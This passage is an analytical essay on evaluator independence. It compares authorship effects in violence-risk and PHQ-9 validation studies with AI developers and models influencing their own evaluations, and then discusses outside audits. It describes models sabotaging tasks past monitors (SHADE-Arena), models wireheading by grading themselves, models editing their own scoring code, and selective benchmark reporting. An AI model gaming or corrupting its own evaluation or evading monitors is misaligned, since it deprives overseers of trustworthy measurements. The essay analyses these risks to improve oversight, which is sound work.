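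The review describes the authorship effect as specific to journal articles, but only two of the designers' samples came from outside journals. Those two gave a ratio of 8.73, higher than in the journals, with a 95% range from about 2 to 37. The regression for the same papers points the other way, and the review doesn't explain why. Two samples are too few to show whether the effect exists outside journals.

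The result also depends on how the analysis groups people at moderate risk. The main analysis grouped them with high-risk people. When the reviewers grouped them with low-risk people, the designers' advantage in the regression fell from a factor of about 2.3 to about 1.4, which could easily be due to chance. Adjusting the main analysis for the type of offence and the samples' age and ethnic make-up increased the estimated advantage but made it too uncertain to be statistically significant.

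Two other analyses found no authorship effect. In 2010, Harris, Rice and Quinsey re-analysed studies of two tools they had designed, both of which Blair and colleagues had reviewed. After adding unpublished studies and removing overlapping samples, they found that designers and outsiders got similar results. According to Singh and colleagues, the re-analysis included no statistical test of the difference. A master's thesis supervised by designers of other tools also concluded that there was no authorship effect, because the 95% ranges for designers and outsiders overlapped.

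Overlapping ranges don't rule out a real difference. Suppose two groups average 10 and 13, each with a standard error of 1. Their ranges, roughly 8 to 12 and 11 to 15, overlap, but the difference of 3 has a standard error of about 1.4, so it is statistically significant.

Harris, Rice and Quinsey had an interest in finding no effect, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat their analysis. But that interest doesn't show that their figures are wrong, and dismissing the figures because of it would assume the effect in dispute. They improved on the earlier review by including unpublished studies and excluding overlapping samples. A stronger objection is that Singh and colleagues did the same and still found a gap across a wider set of tools.

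### The PHQ-9 depression questionnaire

The PHQ-9 is a nine-item questionnaire that doctors use to screen for depression. Manea, Boehnke and colleagues (2017), in *Are there researcher allegiance effects in diagnostic validation studies of the PHQ-9?*, compared studies linked to its developers with independent ones. Every study checked the questionnaire against a structured diagnostic interview. Sensitivity is the share of depressed patients that the questionnaire identifies, and specificity is the share of patients without depression that it clears. Doctors can score the answers with a rule based on the psychiatric criteria for depression, or add up the points and treat a total of 10 or more as positive.

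| Scoring method | Studies | Sensitivity | Specificity | DOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic rule, developer-linked | 7 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 64.4 |
| Diagnostic rule, independent | 20 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 15.1 |
| 10 points or more, developer-linked | 5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 49.3 |
| 10 points or more, independent | 26 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 25.0 |

Suppose a clinic uses the diagnostic rule to screen 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are depressed. The rule would miss 23 of the 100 according to the developer-linked figures and 52 according to the independent figures. It would produce about 54 false alarms according to either set. The results for the two scoring methods are not independent of each other, because three of the five developer-linked studies of the points method are also among the seven for the diagnostic rule.

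Manea and colleagues looked for explanations for the gap other than bias. The gap remained when they included only studies that used the same diagnostic interview, and when they included only those in English or with an adequate translation. Timing is harder to rule out as an explanation. In studies of the diagnostic rule, 86% of the developer-linked teams held the interview within two weeks of the questionnaire, compared with 70% of the independent teams. A patient's depression can improve or worsen over a longer delay, which makes the questionnaire look less accurate. The reviewers concluded that they could neither establish an authorship effect nor rule one out.

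Disclosure was patchy here too, in both developer-linked and independent studies. For the diagnostic rule, four of the seven developer-linked studies and 12 of the 20 independent ones had no conflict-of-interest statement. One developer-linked paper acknowledged grants from Pfizer, which had funded the questionnaire's development, and declared in the same sentence that there was no conflict.

### Careful use, flexible analysis and selective publication

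Lilienfeld and Jones (2008) point out in *Allegiance Effects in Assessment* that an authorship effect itself needs explaining. The explanation may be innocent: designers know their tool well, so they may collect better information, score it more accurately and do more to keep their raters consistent. If so, their figures are correct for people who use the tool as they do. But a prison that buys the tool and trains its staff in an afternoon should still expect results closer to the independent figures.

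The evidence that designers get better results by using their instruments more carefully is mixed. In the violence review, the designers' results varied no more than chance would produce, whereas about 82% of the variation among independent samples was beyond chance. Uniform procedures could explain the designers' consistency. Singh and colleagues found no sign that raters' training or consistency accounted for the gap, but this was a weak test because training was reported for only 36% of the samples. In the PHQ-9 studies, most patients filled in the questionnaire themselves, so a skilled administrator could do little to improve the answers. Care could still matter in the translation, the timing and the diagnostic interview.

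Lilienfeld and Jones suggest checking whether the effect is larger for tools that leave more to the examiner's judgement. If it isn't, the effect probably arises when researchers analyse and report their data. In the violence review, designers' ratios were 2.1 times the independent ones for fixed formulas and 1.7 times for judgement-based tools. This weakly suggests that the effect arises in analysis and reporting, but each figure is based on only about six designers' samples.

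Researchers can bias an analysis without being dishonest. They must decide which participants to exclude, how to fill in missing data and whether to report subgroups, and the hope of a good result can influence each decision. They are also more likely to look for mistakes when a result disappoints them. Suppose ten studies each contain a data error, with five errors raising the tool's score and five lowering it. A researcher who rechecks only the low results will fix the five errors that lowered the score and miss the rest, so the tool's average score will be too high.

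Researchers can also measure several outcomes and report only some. Lilienfeld and Jones cite Chan and Altman's 2005 study of medical trials, which found that about 20% of outcomes went unreported, and that these were about twice as likely to be non-significant as significant. Among researchers who said they had reported everything, 32% had described an outcome in their methods that was missing from their results.

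In the violence review, Singh and colleagues used each tool's standard cut-offs and asked the researchers for new tables when a study had used different ones. Designers therefore couldn't have produced the gap by choosing a convenient cut-off for each study, though they could have made other choices that favoured the tool.

If designers held back studies in which their tool did badly, this would produce an authorship effect. Journals would not produce one by rejecting poor results, provided they treated all authors alike. In the violence review, the ratio from independent studies was almost the same in journals (3.09) as elsewhere (3.07), so there is no sign that journals favoured high scores.

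If the designers' true results had the same average and spread as the independent ones, they would have had to leave about the worst 40% unpublished to raise the ratio from 3.08 to 6.22 by selection alone. That would mean seven or eight unpublished samples in addition to the 11 in the main comparison. This is possible, but the remaining results would probably still vary more than the designers' published results did.

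Existing studies can't separate these explanations, but researchers could collect data that would.

| Explanation | Data needed | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Careful use | Designers and outsiders score the same people without knowing the outcomes, and a third party analyses both sets of scores | The designers' scores predict better |
| Flexible analysis | Outsiders re-analyse the designers' raw data by rules fixed in advance | The designers' advantage shrinks |
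| Selective publication | A public register lists every study at its start | Designers' unpublished results are worse than their published ones |

A register would also expose missing outcomes, but only if researchers list every measure in advance. Lilienfeld and Jones also recommend that supporters and critics of a tool run studies together, after agreeing on what would count as success. In psychotherapy research, teams whose first and second authors had different loyalties tended to report smaller effects. This fits the advice but doesn't prove that mixed teams are more accurate.

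### Recent tools with few independent tests

Some tools still have hardly any independent evidence. Räz (2022), in *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, examined FOTRES, a tool that the German-speaking Swiss cantons require for assessing high-risk offenders. The only study of the tool's predictive accuracy covered 109 men from one prison. At least three of that study's authors had helped to develop FOTRES, and they did not disclose this, although the journal required it. The study tested version 2.0, but the cantons now use version 3.0, whose scoring formula the owner keeps secret.

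Räz infers from the authorship effect that the study's accuracy figure is probably optimistic. This is reasonable, but an average gap across many studies can't show that a particular study's figure is inflated. A direct comparison of FOTRES studies is more informative. The developers' team found excellent agreement between raters, while a small independent study found low to medium agreement.

*Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar concentration of authorship in 20 studies, available by the end of 2021, of six tools for judging whether someone will commit extremist violence. Thirteen of the studies concerned the TRAP-18, a commercial tool. Its lead developer, J. Reid Meloy, was an author of eight of those studies and may receive royalties. The reviewers stress that they do not imply misconduct,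 and call for independent replication.

Across four studies, TRAP-18 scores had a pooled correlation of 0.62 with violence, compared with roughly 0.30 to 0.48 for established tools in neighbouring fields. The reviewers call this unusually high. Meloy's involvement can't explain this, because he co-wrote only one of the four studies and it had the lowest correlation, 0.21. Without that study, the pooled correlation rises to 0.71.

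A more likely cause is that all 20 studies were retrospective. Researchers scored each person after the violence had happened or failed to happen, so knowing the outcome could have influenced the scores. The review shows that designers still do much of the testing of their own tools, but it doesn't show that this has inflated the TRAP-18's results.

### From judging a tool to measuring oneself

These findings apply only partly to an agent that writes a program to measure its own autonomy. The agent is both the designer and the subject, whereas the designer of a violence risk score is not one of the prisoners it rates.

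The psychologists could check their instruments against police and court records of whether a prisoner reoffended, which designers can't easily change. Self-measurement often lacks such an outside check, and Nao had no similar record to test mirror.py against.

The incentives also differ. The designer of a risk score benefits if it predicts well and can honestly achieve that by making it more accurate, whereas an AI developer benefits when its model scores well, and an inaccurate test can produce a high score just as easily as an accurate one.

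The defence that designers use their own instruments more carefully is also weaker when a model measures itself. A psychologist who designed a questionnaire may well understand it better than other users do, but Blandfort and Pawar found that models had no special advantage in reading their own records.

Selective checking carries over most directly, because it requires only an expectation about the result. Nao investigated mirror.py because it kept giving advice Nao didn't want to follow. If an equally faulty comparison had rated Nao's autonomy highly, Nao might never have looked at the code. An agent can reduce this bias by checking welcome results as often as unwelcome ones, on a schedule set before it sees them.

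The factor of two is a ratio of odds for tools that predict violence, so halving an agent's autonomy score would not correct it for bias. The method of comparison is more useful. Someone other than the agent could write a second program to measure autonomy from the same logs, without seeing the agent's program, and a person could check the cases where the results differ. If most of the errors in the agent's program favoured the agent, that would be evidence of bias in the program's design.

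## Models and developers that influence their own evaluation

An AI developer can retrain a model until it passes the developer's own tests, whereas the designer of a risk score can't retrain prisoners to behave as the score predicts. The developer can then choose which results to publish. The model can also affect its own evaluation, because developers now use models to repair the software that runs the tests, and some experimental agents learn from grades they give themselves.

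### Training until the tests pass

During training, a developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Suppose the developer runs the same safety tests on every checkpoint, uses the failures to adjust the training, and releases the first checkpoint that passes. This procedure guarantees that every released model has passed the tests, but a model could pass by behaving well everywhere, by behaving well only in the situations tested, or by recognising tests and behaving well only during them.

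A model can also pass by luck alone. In this invented example, a model misbehaves in 10% of situations, and further training doesn't change that. The developer tests each checkpoint on 100 situations and will release one that misbehaves in five or fewer. A single checkpoint has a 5.8% chance of passing, but the developer has many checkpoints, and each one tested makes it more likely that at least one will pass.

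| Checkpoints tested | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 20 | 69% |
| 50 | 95% |

The developer would report a rate of 5% or less for a model whose true rate is 10%. The table treats the checkpoints' results as independent, but neighbouring checkpoints behave alike, so lucky passes would be somewhat rarer in practice. The number of attempts is informative because a model that really misbehaves in only 2% of situations has a 98% chance of passing the first time. A developer that publishes the results for every checkpoint therefore tells readers much more than one that publishes only the last.

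The usual remedy is a held-out test, which the developer keeps aside until training is over. A checkpoint that passed by luck has only a 5.8% chance of passing a fresh set of 100 situations. But a held-out test works properly only once, because if the developer responds to a failure by training further and reusing the test, it becomes part of how the checkpoint is selected. After ten rounds, the chance of a lucky pass is back to 45%.

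New questions of the same kind also won't reveal that training fixed only the kind of misbehaviour tested. Suppose half of the model's misbehaviour occurs in programming and half in long conversations, but all the tests concern programming. Training could reduce the measured rate to zero without changing how the model behaves in long conversations, and new programming tests would show zero again. To detect the remaining misbehaviour, the developer would need a different kind of evidence, such as records of real use or tests by outsiders who choose their own scenarios.

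Anthropic used both remedies for Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. According to Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, the company generated many of its test prompts afresh for each run and kept its test scenarios out of training. It trained on some model-written data about lesser faults such as sycophancy, but not on the most serious behaviour it tested for, such as sabotaging research. It also examined pilot use of the model and parts of its internal workings. These precautions make it hard for a model to pass by memorising the tests, but a developer that trains until its testers can no longer provoke bad behaviour is still selecting for models that behave well on the tests they think of.

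Developers can also err on the side of caution when they select results. To measure dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons, Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6, including some without safety training, and used the highest score from any of them. Because scores vary partly by chance, using the highest one tends to make the model look more dangerous than it is.

The company had more freedom in interpreting the scores. It had decided in advance that benchmark scores below certain thresholds would rule out a model's ability to replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and Opus 4.6 roughly reached those thresholds. Anthropic ruled it out anyway, relying mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the job. This may well be right, since the benchmark tasks are much shorter than the work a job involves. But Anthropic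 switched to its own staff's opinions after seeing the benchmark results. It did reduce the consequences of that switch by writing the sabotage report that a model over the threshold would have required. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that this section of the company's separate February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

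### Choosing which score to publish

A developer can mislead readers without publishing a false number, because a model usually has several true scores on the same benchmark. The Opus 4.6 system card has good examples, since Anthropic published the alternative scores.

| Benchmark and model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (tool use), Opus 4.6 | 59.5% at maximum reasoning effort | 62.7% at high effort |
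| SWE-bench Verified (software repair), Opus 4.6 | 80.8% with the standard instructions | 81.4% with added advice |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work), GPT-5.2-Codex | 57.5% in a neutral harness | 64.7% in OpenAI's own harness |

Opus 4.6's rank on MCP-Atlas depended on the effort setting. At maximum effort it scored 59.5% and came third among the five models in Anthropic's summary, but the 62.7% it scored at a lower setting would have put it first. Anthropic's rule was to use maximum effort, and it followed that rule here, reporting the higher score in a footnote. A company without such a rule could choose whichever setting gave its model the best score on each benchmark.

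A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. Opus 4.6 scored 65.4% on Terminal-Bench in the neutral harness. That was 7.9 points higher than GPT-5.2-Codex scored in the same harness, but only 0.7 points higher than it scored in OpenAI's harness, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both comparisons are defensible, because the first holds the software constant and the second tests GPT-5.2-Codex with the software built for it. Anthropic used the second comparison, which is less flattering to Opus 4.6, in its summary.

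A harness can have an even larger effect. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 on 37 Terminal-Bench tasks, three times each. It solved 59.5% of them in Anthropic's Claude Code and 41.7% in L3M, an experimental harness they had built at Amazon, so the researchers were publishing an unwelcome result about their own product. When an outsider's score falls well below a developer's, the outsider should first try to reproduce the developer's setup and then change one thing at a time. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the developer exaggerated or the two parties measured different things.

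Anthropic also rechecked results that it presumably liked. After the release, a better method of detecting cheating led the company to lower three of Opus 4.6's scores by 0.1 to 0.24 points. But the company still had to choose how to make these corrections. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, it marked three tainted answers from a single agent as wrong. For a team of agents, it removed the leaked material and reran the 11 tainted questions, and the team got eight of them right.

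This evidence comes from one unusually open document, so it shows how much room developers have to influence their own evaluations, not how often they do so. The selective reporting that Kearns describes on Chatbot Arena is evidence that some do. Outsiders have trouble judging even a frank developer because they can't see what it left out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi praised Anthropic for revealing alarming facts in August 2026 that it didn't have to disclose, but only on the assumption that it hadn't silently omitted the worst. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one disclosure was that safeguards had been missing from contractors' conversations for eleven months.

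### When a model repairs its own evaluation

In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used the model extensively to debug "its own evaluation infrastructure", analyse results and fix problems. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with harmful aims of its own, could use such work to influence the measurements. It judged the risk small because it believes its training methods are unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals, and because it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

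Relying on the lack of evidence sounds circular, since a model that had corrupted its evaluation would also have left no evidence. How circular it is depends on how easily the model could have corrupted the evaluation. Suppose 1 in 100 models has hidden harmful goals, and a sound assessment misses those goals 10% of the time and never raises a false alarm.

| Share of misaligned models able to corrupt the assessment unnoticed | Chance of hidden goals after a clean result |
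|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| A quarter | 0.3% |
| Half | 0.6% |
| All | 1% |

A clean result provides some evidence in every row except the last, where it leaves the chance at the original 1%. Anthropic's argument therefore also depends on the claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't have undermined the assessment unnoticed, which the company defends separately in the *Sabotage Risk Report*.

Some of Anthropic's evidence is open to the same doubt. In a test called SHADE-Arena, testers told Opus 4.6 to carry out a suspicious side task while appearing to do only its main job, and it succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. If every failure meant discovery, a model with that success rate would have a 99.4% chance of being caught at least once in three attempts. But a model good at hiding its abilities might hide them on this test too, and a hurried engineer accepting a bug fix is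 probably a weaker monitor than the one in the test. Anthropic says SHADE-Arena doesn't provide strong evidence, and it has no confidence in the results of a second, similar test.

Other evidence depends less on the software that Opus 4.6 repaired. The model made careless mistakes in ordinary work, such as miscalculating dates and accidentally deleting files, which suggests that it couldn't have kept up a deception across thousands of interactions. Three outside organisations also tested it, presumably with their own software. Anthropic has also tried its auditing methods on models it deliberately made to misbehave. An automated auditor identified the odd behaviour in 7 of 10 cases, and in another exercise a person working with an auditing agent identified all three sabotaging models in a group of five. These exercises used weaker models, and they didn't test whether auditors could find a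 misaligned model that had also worked on the audit's software.

So the clean assessment is still evidence, but weaker. Anthropic's belief about its training methods adds a starting estimate, 1 in 100 in the example, that doesn't come from the evaluation of Opus 4.6. The company gives three reasons for this belief. Earlier Claude models had been widely used without showing warning signs of consistent harmful goals. Anthropic's training tasks give a model little incentive to seek power. And researchers who tried to create misaligned models found that small changes to normal training didn't readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment.

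This support isn't wholly independent of Claude either, because the estimate for Opus 4.6 rests partly on the judgement of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had Opus 4.5 read the code of the training tasks and rate each one from 0 to 100 for whether it might encourage power-seeking. The grader failed to run on a small minority of tasks, and none of the others scored above 18.

Both of Anthropic's reasons also concern a model with hidden goals, and neither covers ordinary mistakes. Suppose a model is tested on 100 safety scenarios, of which 10 crash, and it misbehaves in five of the other 90. Asked to fix the crashes, the model changes the evaluation program to leave out crashed scenarios, so the reported rate of misbehaviour is 5.6%. If eight of the 10 crashes happened because the model misbehaved by deleting something important, the correct rate is 13%. The error is unintentional,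 and a tired engineer could have made the same change. Anthropic did recognise the underlying problem, warning that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

When a model has changed the scoring code, developers can check for sabotage and mistakes by running the old and new versions on the same transcripts, including some with known faults. A person who didn't ask for the change should look at every score that differs.

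### What changed after Opus 4.6

Within two months, Anthropic had less confidence in all three supports for its starting estimate. In its *Alignment Risk Update* of 7 April 2026, on Claude Mythos Preview, the company gave less weight to its experience with earlier models because the jump in capability was larger than in previous releases. It had limited confidence that the experiments with deliberately misaligned models would carry over to a much more capable model. When it checked the training tasks, it found and fixed numerous problems but missed others until after the model had trained on them.

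Anthropic also reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think these errors posed significant safety risks at the model's level of capability, but said the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. However, it had improved its monitoring and alignment assessment, and people had now read the training tasks that scored highest for power-seeking and found nothing worrying. It rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for previous models.

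In its Risk Report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company also said that Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The share may be different for evaluation software, but models have probably had more opportunities to work on the tools that measure them since February.

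In a later post about the incidents, Anthropic said it had made its training and evaluation environments more secure and had set criteria for what it reports and when. Fixed reporting criteria are directly relevant to selective publication. Secure environments help with a different problem from the one disclosed in February, because isolating a model from the internet doesn't determine who checks its changes to the scoring code.

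### Agents rewarded by their own grades

Self-improving programs have long needed someone else to judge them. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, could rewrite its own rules of thumb, but its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Developers would like to do without such a user, and the simplest way is to let a model grade its own work and learn from the grades.

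Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, explain why this tends to go wrong. (Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of success instead of succeeding. The word comes from experiments in which rats pressed on and on for electrical stimulation of their brains.) Suppose a model can always give itself the top grade of 1, while honest work earns at most r on average, with r below 1. Each later reward counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is also below 1. Claiming the top grade every time is then worth

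1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − γ)

If the model works honestly once and claims the top grade from then on, the total is worth at most r + γ ÷ (1 − γ). Claiming the top grade from the start is worth 1 − r more, and this difference is always positive. If honest work earns r = 0.2, each honest round reduces the model's reward by 0.8.

The proof's conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions, so the interesting question is whether models learn the shortcut in real training. Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on arithmetic, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and summarising news articles. They compared three arrangements. In the first, an outside measure of quality set the reward and the model did not grade itself. In the second, the model graded itself, but the outside measure still set the reward. In the third, the model's own grade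 was the reward.

When the Llama model's reward for a summary was its own grade, the reward rose to about 0.95, while quality by an outside measure stayed at about 0.05. When the outside measure was the reward, quality was about 0.20. The training method makes whatever the model has just written more likely if the reward was above the recent average. A high grade therefore makes both the grade and the summary that came with it more likely, however bad the summary is. Once nearly all the grades are close to 1, no summary earns much more than average, so training does little to improve the summaries.

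The model also graded its summaries too highly when the grade had no effect on its reward. Its self-grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.55 in that case and by 0.92 when the grade was the reward, so the reward added roughly 0.37. Part of the 0.55 may come from the measure, which counts words shared with a reference summary and can underrate a good summary that uses different words. The comparison between the two cases is more reliable because the models received the same instructions in both.

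The models inflated their grades less when tasks had clear right answers. Inflation reached only about 0.20 for film reviews, and it was near zero or negative for reviews and arithmetic when the grade didn't set the reward. A model can learn a task while inflating its grades, as Mistral did when it got 75% of its arithmetic right but exaggerated its grades. Africa and Ting warn that separating the grade from the reward may not be enough for more capable models, which might infer that good grades influence whether a developer deploys them. They couldn't test this with their two small models.

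Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself has a similar flaw. A developer might train an agent to keep only the conclusions that pass its self-assessment. Agolli points out that the agent can meet this goal by reasoning better or by learning to approve whatever it keeps, and measured agreement would rise just as much either way.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

An outside measure isn't always available. Developers can check an automatic reviewer against the human decisions that exist for many scientific papers, but no such decision exists for a paper that an agent has just written. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) address this problem by improving agents and their evaluators together. The name refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting to one another, and to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that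 rewrites its own code when it can prove that the change is an improvement.

The system keeps a growing collection of programs, each containing, for example, a writer, a reviewer and an agent that edits the code of both. It divides the search into periods called epochs, which work as follows:

1. One reviewer stays frozen for the whole epoch and grades the papers of every writer, so all the writers face the same standard.
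2. New reviewers compete in the meantime to match human decisions on a fixed set of papers, which Iacob and colleagues call the anchor.
3. At the end of the epoch, the best challenger replaces the frozen reviewer if it has the higher score on the anchor. A tie leaves the old reviewer in place.
4. The system erases every grade that depended on the old reviewer, so that it doesn't mix two standards.

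The grades a writer receives do not affect which reviewer takes over. A reviewer that gives high marks to please the writers gains nothing unless it also matches the human decisions better.

The system also guards against lucky challengers by comparing cautious estimates of accuracy instead of raw scores. Each estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution of plausible accuracies, where S is the number of successes and F is the number of failures. An incumbent that was right on 80 of 100 papers gets an estimate of about 0.73. A challenger that was right on nine of 10 gets 0.64, so it needs good results on more papers to replace the incumbent. If every estimate is within η of the reviewer's true accuracy on the anchor, picking the highest estimate can lower accuracy by at most 2η. With an η of 0.03, a replacement could be at most six percentage points less accurate than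 the old reviewer.

The editing agent sees results only on training examples. The search uses a second set of examples to choose which programs and reviewers to keep. A third set, the held-out test, is used only for the final scores, after the search is over.

In programming, where executable tests provide an outside standard, adding an evolving code reviewer helped modestly. The resulting agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks on the DeepSWE benchmark, compared with 75.0% for a search with fixed evaluators. These percentages are consistent with 28 held-out tasks, which would make the difference two tasks.

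The results on mathematical proofs show why the choice of graders matters. Three automatic graders scored the proofs from 0 to 7, and one grader had evolved in the same system as the winning prover.

| Prover | Mean score, all three graders | Mean score without the system's own grader |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved with its grader | 4.33 | 4.03 |
| Built by people for Olympiad problems | 4.07 | 4.08 |

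The evolved prover's lead over the human-built one disappears when the grader it evolved with is excluded. Assuming the three graders were weighted equally, that grader gave the evolved prover about 4.9 and the human-built one about 4.1. The grader may be biased towards the evolved prover, or its judgement may be better, since it matched human grades more accurately than the other graders did. The margins of error, about 0.4 points on each three-grader mean, are too wide to distinguish between these explanations.

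A panel of four automatic reviewers accepted 40.5% of the best evolved writer's papers and 21.8% of the papers from the search with fixed evaluators. Without the reviewer that evolved in the same system, the figures are about 44% and 26%, so the improvement doesn't depend on that reviewer. But individual reviewers accepted between 5% and 86% of the best writer's papers. Because they disagreed so much, the panel's results can suggest which writer is better but are weak evidence that the papers are good, and no human reviewer saw them.

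The anchor has another weakness because reviewers learn from human decisions but then grade machine-written papers. In the search with fixed evaluators, the reviewer accepted machine-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues corrected this by collecting the machine-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarding later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the human decisions.

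Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two kinds of paper are equally good, which nobody checked. The correction treats every machine-written paper in the collection as one that deserved rejection. This is a reasonable guess, given how lenient the old reviewers were, but it is still an assumption that the designers built into the instrument.

### Separate custody of the evaluator

An agent that can change the software that grades it could interfere with the grading directly. The Red Queen Gödel Machine deals with this by keeping the scoring software fixed while nearly everything else evolves. Eisenach and colleagues propose as a general rule that when an agent improves its own harness, someone other than the optimiser should hold the specification and the evaluation criteria.

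L3M is software written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about a program. One of its proofs shows that an agent cannot give a subordinate more authority than the agent itself has. If an agent changes the code so that this is no longer true, the program won't build. But if the agent also weakens the statement of the theorem, the program may build. A successful build is therefore evidence of safety only if the agent couldn't edit the theorem.

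L3M enforces the separation with grants, which are records of what each agent may read, write or run. An agent can't extend its own grant, and permission to change the evaluation criteria would be in a separate grant from permission to improve the code. The software, not the agent, logs what the agent did. Nao had no such protection, since it wrote both its activity records and the program that read them. Eisenach and colleagues report no measured benefit from using L3M to improve agents, so the rule is supported only by argument.

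Giving someone else control of the criteria stops an agent from lowering the standard, but the standard may still be wrong. If someone else had controlled the criteria in mirror.py, Nao couldn't have rewritten them to get a better score. But the program would still have wrongly treated an instruction as a description, and Nao, who noticed the mistake, couldn't have fixed it. The party being measured needs a way to propose changes without the power to make them. L3M already works this way for the files that define an agent's role. An agent can draft a new version, but only a person can publish it.

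## What makes an outside audit independent

When an AI system can influence its own evaluation, the obvious remedy is an outside audit by a party that neither built the system nor gains from a favourable result. Few auditors fully meet this standard, because the developer may still choose the auditor, pay the fee, supply the tests, or decide what the auditor can examine or what the public can read.

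| Part of independence | What can go wrong without it | Cause of bias it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else chooses the auditor | The developer looks for a lenient one | Stake in the outcome |
| Someone else pays | The auditor softens its findings to keep the client | Stake in the outcome |
| The auditor designs the instrument | The developer's assumptions carry over | Honest assumptions, and shared errors if the auditor also uses a different checker |
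| The auditor can see what it asks for | The developer shows only favourable material | Stake in the outcome |
| The auditor controls publication | Bad results stay private | Stake in the outcome |

Four of the five parts mainly address bias from a stake in the outcome. Only control over the instrument directly addresses bias from assumptions made in good faith, although access helps a little, because an auditor who can read the scoring code may notice what its builder took for granted. An audit can therefore be free of conflicts of interest and still repeat the developer's mistakes.

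Each part of an auditor's independence usually needs more than a rule against the most obvious abuse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of leading AI companies, says that an auditor's fee should not depend on its findings. But an auditor with a fixed fee may still worry about losing future work or access, so for high-assurance audits the proposal requires the money to come from someone other than the company. Publication needs similar care because developers have secrets to protect. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether a redaction affects the conclusions.

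### Outsiders who use the developer's instrument

If a stranger with no stake in Nao had run mirror.py on the same logs, they would have got the same count, alarm and advice. This would have removed any suspicion that Nao had tampered with the count or hidden a bad result, but the program would still have wrongly treated an instruction as a description.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) use the term "execution without design" for running tests that others designed. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, they examined three joint tests of AI models by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In the 2025 test of AI agents, Singapore and the United Kingdom led the work and built the scoring tools, while the EU AI Office ran tests it had not designed.

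Kenya's institute had nearly the opposite role. It wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the leads ran those tasks and scored them with their own tools. Adan and colleagues therefore divide control over design into two levels: contributing content, such as tasks or translations, and setting the framework, which includes defining harm and choosing how to score. Kenya had some control over content but none over the framework, so its new tasks couldn't correct faulty scoring.

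The automated scoring in that test was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kiswahili was the language Kenya's researchers had worked on, and India had no institute in the network. So the people best placed to notice the scorer's mistakes had little or no control over it. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their records can't show that this division of work caused the errors. A scorer built in Nairobi might have struggled too, because existing safety data covers African languages poorly.

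*Frontier AI Auditing* recognises the problem and recommends that auditors choose their own metrics and success criteria. Yet in its sample conclusion for the second of its four assurance levels, the auditor reports reproducing the company's own capability evaluations. Reproducing a result can expose an invented number or a favourable selection of runs, but it can't show that the test measures the wrong thing.

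### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from a two-year experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and described it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Plants with high pollution potential had to submit an audit every year. For each audit, an auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reported the readings to the plant and the regulator.

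Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The average price of an audit was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported readings they had not taken. As safeguards, the formal rules let the regulator strike off an auditor for false reports and barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row.

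Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Ordinary arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Random assignment |
| Payment | From the plant, about 24,000 rupees | From a central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat checks | None at first | A random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

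Engineering colleges that never audited this type of plant made the repeat checks without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. Late in the second year, the colleges also checked some plants that were under the ordinary arrangement, which gave the researchers a fair comparison.
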